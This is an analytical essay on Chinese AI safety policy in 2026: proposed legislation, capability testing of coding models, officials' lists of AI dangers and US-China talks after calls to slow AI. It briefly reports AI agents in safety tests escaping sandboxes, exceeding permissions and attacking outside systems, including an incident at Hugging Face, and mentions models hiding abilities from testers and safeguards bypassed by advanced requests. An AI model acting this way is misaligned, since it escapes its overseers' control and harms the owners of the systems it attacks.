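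The problem is partly international. Of the twenty companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish such policies, eight had not done so by then, including all three Chinese signatories. Some Chinese companies also test their models without publishing. DeepSeek, for example, has reportedly tested whether its models can replicate themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but kept the results private. Concordia AI's count is therefore a better measure of how much companies disclose than of how cautious they are. This difference matters less to regulators and other developers, who cannot check or learn from unpublished results.

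CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of their attempts. The models refused fewer than 40 percent of requests that used advanced techniques to get around their safeguards.

Fifteen is also a small sample. China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence figure cited in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). Few of these are likely to be near the frontier, so regulators would not have to test them all for catastrophic risks, but somebody has to decide which to test.

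### The AI law and the example of biosecurity

A comprehensive law could give the state clear authority over such models. The State Council included an AI law in its legislative programme in 2023 and again in 2024. The legislature's later plans were vaguer, and Concordia AI concluded in late 2025 that a comprehensive law was still under consideration but not urgent. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research on broader AI legislation. This may not mean that a law is close, since research comes well before a vote and Sun was addressing a foreign audience.

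Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who led one of two unofficial drafts of an AI law, wants legislators to go further. After a general law has passed, Zhou would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or use of particular high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Zhou bases this proposal on leading scientists' warnings about superintelligent systems that threaten human survival. The State Council used a similar power when it stopped approving nuclear reactors in 2011. But Zhou admits that Chinese lawyers do not agree that the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

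Advice can take many years to become law in China, as it did in biosecurity. The 2003 guidelines against implanting edited embryos became criminal law only after 18 years, and only because He Jiankui had ignored them. The first official Chinese text on human control of AI was published in 2021, so five years without a binding rule is not unusually slow.

The AI frameworks have two advantages over the gene-editing guidelines. TC260 revises them every year, and it also writes the technical standards that companies follow to get their chatbots approved. The frameworks can therefore lead to obligations for companies, as they have for labeling AI-generated content, but they have not yet done so for catastrophic risk. A risk-grading standard that included capability tests would be a significant change, particularly if the CAC made it a condition of registration.

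An accident in China would probably speed up legislation, as He Jiankui's experiment did, but it might not produce the law that Yao or Zhou Hui wants. The Biosecurity Law was stricter on foreign access to genetic material than on laboratory accidents, and China's security officials already describe AI partly as a foreign threat. On September 13, 2026, the day before TC260 published version 3.0, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned in a government outlet that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

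## China's response to the 2026 calls to slow AI

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, backed him. The Chinese government and state media attacked the essay within two days. Yet later that month, China and the United States agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI. In November, the two governments discussed minimum guardrails and human control of military AI at a summit in Shenzhen.

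During the same weeks, two senior Chinese officials described what they saw as the main dangers of AI, and only one of them included loss of control.

### A slowdown and a chip ban in one essay

Along with a slowdown, Amodei had proposed that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China, and he wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world. A Chinese official could easily read this as a plan for American companies to slow down without losing their lead.

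China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's essay as fearmongering on September 14, and the commerce ministry also responded, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). The state-backed *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" that only looked like a rational statement about safety, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Another *Global Times* article, which People's Daily Online republished as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), quoted an expert who called Amodei's claims "hostile" and "groundless". China Daily wrote that the aim was "to blunt China's AI advance", according to Morales's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* (2026).

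Most of this criticism was about the chip ban and Amodei's motives, and much less of it was about whether AI might escape human control. Chinese state media do cover that subject. On September 10 the *Global Times* reported a warning by three Anthropic researchers that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, translates the report from a state news site that republished it under a headline about a "doomsday warning". Four days after its report, the *Global Times* was attacking the slowdown. This fits Sheehan and Zhuang's observation that an attack on the Party keeps any proposal attached to it from being heard. But reporting an American's fears does not hurt China, whereas a slowdown would, so the newspaper might have opposed Amodei even if he had left out the chip ban.

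Chinese technology executives said little. *Le Grand Continent* contrasted their discretion, and that of China's leaders, with the Americans' public appeals. The executives' reticence is hard to interpret because they have less freedom than Chinese scientists to shape public debate.

Beijing was responding to a foreign company's proposal, not to an offer from the American government. President Trump attacked Amodei on social media on September 14, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Politicians to Humanity* (2026), and other American politicians also opposed slowing AI. China's reaction is therefore evidence of how it treats a proposal from a foreign company that also wants to cut off China's chip supply, but much weaker evidence of how it would treat a formal American offer for both countries to slow down.

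### The regulator's five dangers

The CAC gave its view of AI's dangers before Amodei wrote. On September 1, Wang Lihong, deputy head of its cybersecurity coordination bureau, spoke at a press conference for China's annual cybersecurity week. 光明网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) ("The CAC on Five AI Safety Risks") reports that Wang named five:

1. Built-in weaknesses of the technology, such as opaque reasoning, bias and errors that a tiny change in the input can cause.
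2. A leap in models' abilities that makes older security methods obsolete and brings a risk of "extreme loss of control".
3. AI agents with so much access to a computer that an attacker could turn them into spies or weapons.
4. Misuse, including harmful content and easier access to risky biological research, along with the loss of jobs.
5. "Technological hegemony", under which certain countries use export controls and other means to hold back the rest.

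Wang's examples of "loss of control" were more serious than an ordinary malfunction, which the term can also mean in Chinese. Wang said that in recent safety tests, agents had escaped their sandboxes (isolated test environments), exceeded their permissions and attacked real systems outside. This description matches the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, although Wang did not name a company.

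Chinese scientists were discussing that incident by July 25, when the China Association for Science and Technology held a forum on AI ethics in Beijing. *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”* ("Experts Discuss Making AI Do Good"; 招, 刘 and 孔, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Zeng Yi described a catalogue of 176 kinds of harmful human behaviour. Models had so far displayed fewer than 30 of them, so Zeng thought many risks had yet to appear. Chen Xiaoping, a roboticist, warned that failures in AI-run infrastructure could cause a public safety disaster.

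About five weeks later, loss of control was on the regulator's list. The forum may not have influenced the CAC, which could have learned of the incident from the news. But scientists who fear loss of control had no visible incident to point to until July, when one occurred involving an American company.

### The security minister's six

Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security (MSS), which is responsible for intelligence and counter-intelligence. On September 13, he published a longer list in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine run by the CAC. The Chinese financial site JRJ reprinted the passage on risks.

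Chen put political security first. He wrote that by June 2026 more than 500 million people in China were using AI products, which processed over 140 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) a day. He warned that "hostile forces" could use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply and in bulk, directly threatening China's political system and official ideology. Chen was warning about hostile use of AI, as Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) summarises it, and not about an AI that turns hostile by itself.

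The two officials' lists overlap a good deal:

| Danger | Wang Lihong, CAC | Chen Yixin, MSS |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Second, with cyberattack | Not listed |
| Political rumours and propaganda | Harmful content is part of the fourth | First |
| Cyberattack | Second and third | Second |
| Espionage and leaks | Part of the third | Third |
| Foreign control of technology | Fifth | Fourth |
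| Opaque or biased systems | First | Part of the fifth, on social governance |
| Risky biological research | Part of the fourth | Not listed |
| Lost jobs | Part of the fourth | Not listed |
| War | Not listed | Sixth |

Wang and Chen differ most clearly on cyberattacks. Both warned that new models are much better at finding flaws in software. Wang then discussed models that had attacked outside systems during tests, whereas in Chen's account a person or a government is always behind the attack. Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new era, then warned about the countries and organisations that could use such tools against China's critical infrastructure.

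Chen came closest to discussing loss of control in his fifth danger, where he mentioned "black box" algorithms, poisoned training data and automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible. He also warned that outsiders could remotely manipulate agents such as OpenClaw. In each case the remedy is to find out who is responsible or who has interfered, whereas an AI that pursued its own goals would need a different remedy.

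Chen may well accept the principle of human control, which Xi called for in his July speech. *Le Grand Continent* finds that Chen echoes the language of that speech. But Chen was free to choose his six dangers, and he included subjects as broad as social governance and war.

The order of the lists is weaker evidence than their contents. Wang started with flaws in the technology, moved on to its uses and finished with international politics, which is a natural way to arrange a talk. Chen put war last, but a security minister is unlikely to consider war the least serious threat to China. Party doctrine also requires almost any list of this kind to put political security first.

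Chen has also singled out different dangers in different years. Liu reported in the South China Morning Post that, in an earlier article for the same magazine, Chen called the vulnerability of critical infrastructure to attack "our biggest hidden risk". *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (Jiang, 2025) reports that in September 2025 he described foreign efforts to suppress China's cyber industry as the greatest external risk to the country's cybersecurity.

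Chen probably finished his list of risks before Amodei published his essay, although Chen's own essay came out a day after it. Chen had written for a CAC magazine in the same month of the previous year, his figures for 2026 stop in June, and the Ukrainian site InternetUA reported that there was no sign of coordinated timing. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, covers Chen's essay together with China's rejection of the slowdown, but the list is better evidence of what worries his ministry if he didn't write it as a reply.

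### What Chen asks for

Chen opens the essay by calling AI a strategic industry in which innovation is the main driving force and security the baseline (translated by Cowhig, 2026, in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). He does not ask anyone to slow down, and he wants China to rely on its own technology and achieve a "systemic leap" in its AI capabilities.

China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) summarises his recommendations, which include closer coordination between government departments, stricter security reviews, and a supervision platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning. He also asks for more research on chips and software. The platform resembles the monitoring and early warning that Xi called for at the Politburo's 2025 study session. None of the measures in the summary specifically targets a model that escapes its developer's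 control.

But Chen also recommends faster progress on specific laws covering AI research and development as well as its use and supervision. This could matter a great deal for that danger, because such a law could end the exemption in the 2023 rules for models that companies use only internally. Chen is a more powerful advocate for such a law than any of the scientists.

His reasons would affect what such a law required. Legislators worried mainly about spies would require developers to protect their models from theft and screen their staff. Protection from theft also makes misuse less likely, but it would not show whether a model hides its abilities from its testers. The law might treat foreign access more strictly than accidents, as the Biosecurity Law does. Experts could still get other concerns into a security law, as happened with the delivery couriers.

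### Which agency deals with which danger

The two lists largely reflect the duties of the agencies behind them. Wang's bureau deals with technical security, and the CAC guides TC260, whose latest framework discusses loss of control at length. The MSS counters espionage and subversion. In an April 2026 *Qiushi* essay on threats to China in general, Chen again named six. Trivium China's *China’s spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) lists them, beginning with foreign-backed subversion and ending with the technology contest between great powers. Chen's AI essay reflects much the same outlook.

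This may well be because officials have divided up the risks, with loss of control going to the people who write technical standards and political threats to those who can investigate and arrest. It does not show that China's government is unconcerned about loss of control, or that the two agencies are fighting over it; Chen's essay appeared in the CAC's own magazine.

Under that division, no agency has a duty to prevent loss of control. TC260's frameworks are advisory, so the officials who understand the risk best have to persuade other agencies to impose one. The MSS can act at once against a foreign agent who steals a model, but it would have little reason to investigate a Chinese company whose model had misbehaved in a private test. Unless the CAC or another regulator obtained the power to inspect such tests, there might be no agency to investigate the case.

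The Cyberspace Administration of China is still a strong ally for the scientists to have, because it already approves chatbots and serves as the office of a Party commission.

### What China and the United States agreed

Chinese officials had offered to cooperate on AI risks before the American companies called for a slowdown. On June 17, Zhou Haibing, a deputy head of China's planning agency, said the country would explore cooperation on regulating AI and work with others to guard against its risks, according to the Chinese newspaper *National Business Daily*. Even Chen's essay calls for fair and open international rules.

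The incident channel agreed in September is the most practical result of the two meetings. If in July OpenAI's models had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, Chinese investigators would have seen American software attacking a Chinese system. An official who shared Chen's outlook would probably have thought the attack was deliberate. Washington could have used the channel to explain that it was an accident, which might have prevented retaliation if Beijing believed it.

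Such a channel works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry refused a call from the American defence secretary. Officials also have to know about an accident before they can report it. China's central government learned too late about the spread of COVID-19 in Wuhan and the hidden tunnels at Liushenyu, and an AI company in either country could be just as secretive. Explaining an accident might also reveal how a model works or which systems it reached, and Chen wants to keep that kind of information from foreigners.

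Agreeing on minimum guardrails, a subject of the November summit, is harder. Two governments can easily endorse the idea that a model should not help build a biological weapon, but they need a test to find out whether it would. Each would then have to trust the other's results or let outsiders run the test. Wang complained, under the heading of technological hegemony, that certain countries publish false test reports about large models to smear other countries' technology. An official who regards foreign safety tests as propaganda will not readily accept one as proof that China has broken an agreement.

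Human control of military AI has a precedent in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement covers one decision, which neither country was eager to hand to a machine. Military AI in general includes drones, intelligence analysis and target selection, and both armed forces want more of it. Chen wrote that whoever has the better algorithms will hold the initiative on the battlefield, and he cited the American and Israeli war with Iran as a sign of how important AI has become. "Human control" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that an officer launches the drone. Until the two governments agree on a definition, the principle doesn't restrict either of them much.

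Summit commitments of this kind are political. A treaty would need ratification, and the guardrails would bind Chinese developers only if they became a regulation or a compulsory standard. China's official texts on loss of control, including the May 2026 guidelines on AI agents, remain advisory. A dialogue can also lapse. American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, but they issued no joint statement.

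### Why China would talk but not slow down

Chinese officials and newspapers attributed China's response to distrust of American motives, and they had grounds for it. Amodei asked for tighter chip controls, and his company competes with Chinese developers. Distrust does not rule out talks, since governments open emergency channels mainly with rivals. But it is also a convenient explanation, because a government that had no intention of slowing down on any terms would have said much the same about Amodei. China has not had to show what terms it would accept.

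China's position behind the United States gives it a more concrete reason. If the best Chinese models are six months behind the best American ones and both countries are improving at the same speed, halving only the American speed would let China catch up in a year. Halving both speeds would keep the difference in ability the same, but China would then need a year to reach the point where the Americans already were. A country that is behind should therefore welcome a slowdown by its rival and resist one that applies to both. This calculation is too simple, because Chinese developers also learn from American models and would have less to learn from if progress slowed. But it shows why the chip controls mattered so much, since they would slow China as well and take away its chance to catch up.

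Chen's essay supports this explanation. He accuses certain countries of using their advantages in theory, model design and computing power to restrict everyone else, in effect admitting that they are ahead. Being behind also gives China a reason to talk, because it is exposed to powerful American models that it does not control and may learn something about them through dialogue.

The Party's ranking of risks may also matter. People can spread political rumours in China with existing models, so slowing the development of better ones would do almost nothing about the danger at the top of Chen's list. Filters, surveillance and arrests would do more. An official who thinks mainly about political security might sincerely worry about the risks of AI and still see no point in a slowdown.

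But rivalry could explain the refusal without a political ranking of dangers. The American government also opposed a slowdown, and it does not share the Communist Party's concern for regime security. Two rivals who each fear falling behind can refuse to slow down whatever they think about the risk of losing control of AI. The ranking probably has more influence on how China decides which dangers get binding rules at home and which get advice. The evidence favours rivalry and China's weaker position as the main reasons it refused in September, with political priorities making the refusal easier.

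China suspended reactor approvals in 2011 regardless of what other countries did. For AI, an American government offer of a mutual slowdown that both sides could verify, with no new chip controls attached, would be a better test of China's motives than Amodei's essay. If distrust were the main obstacle, the offer should interest China's leaders. If they mostly wanted to catch up, they would ask for chips first or delay answering until the gap was smaller.

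For now, official writers present safety as a way to keep AI growing. In July, according to Xinhua, Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. On December 1, after the Shenzhen summit, an essay in the *People's Daily* described safety and controllability as an increasingly important precondition for high-quality AI development. An official who takes that view has a reason to fund testing and monitoring, but will probably not consider slowing down until an accident threatens growth.
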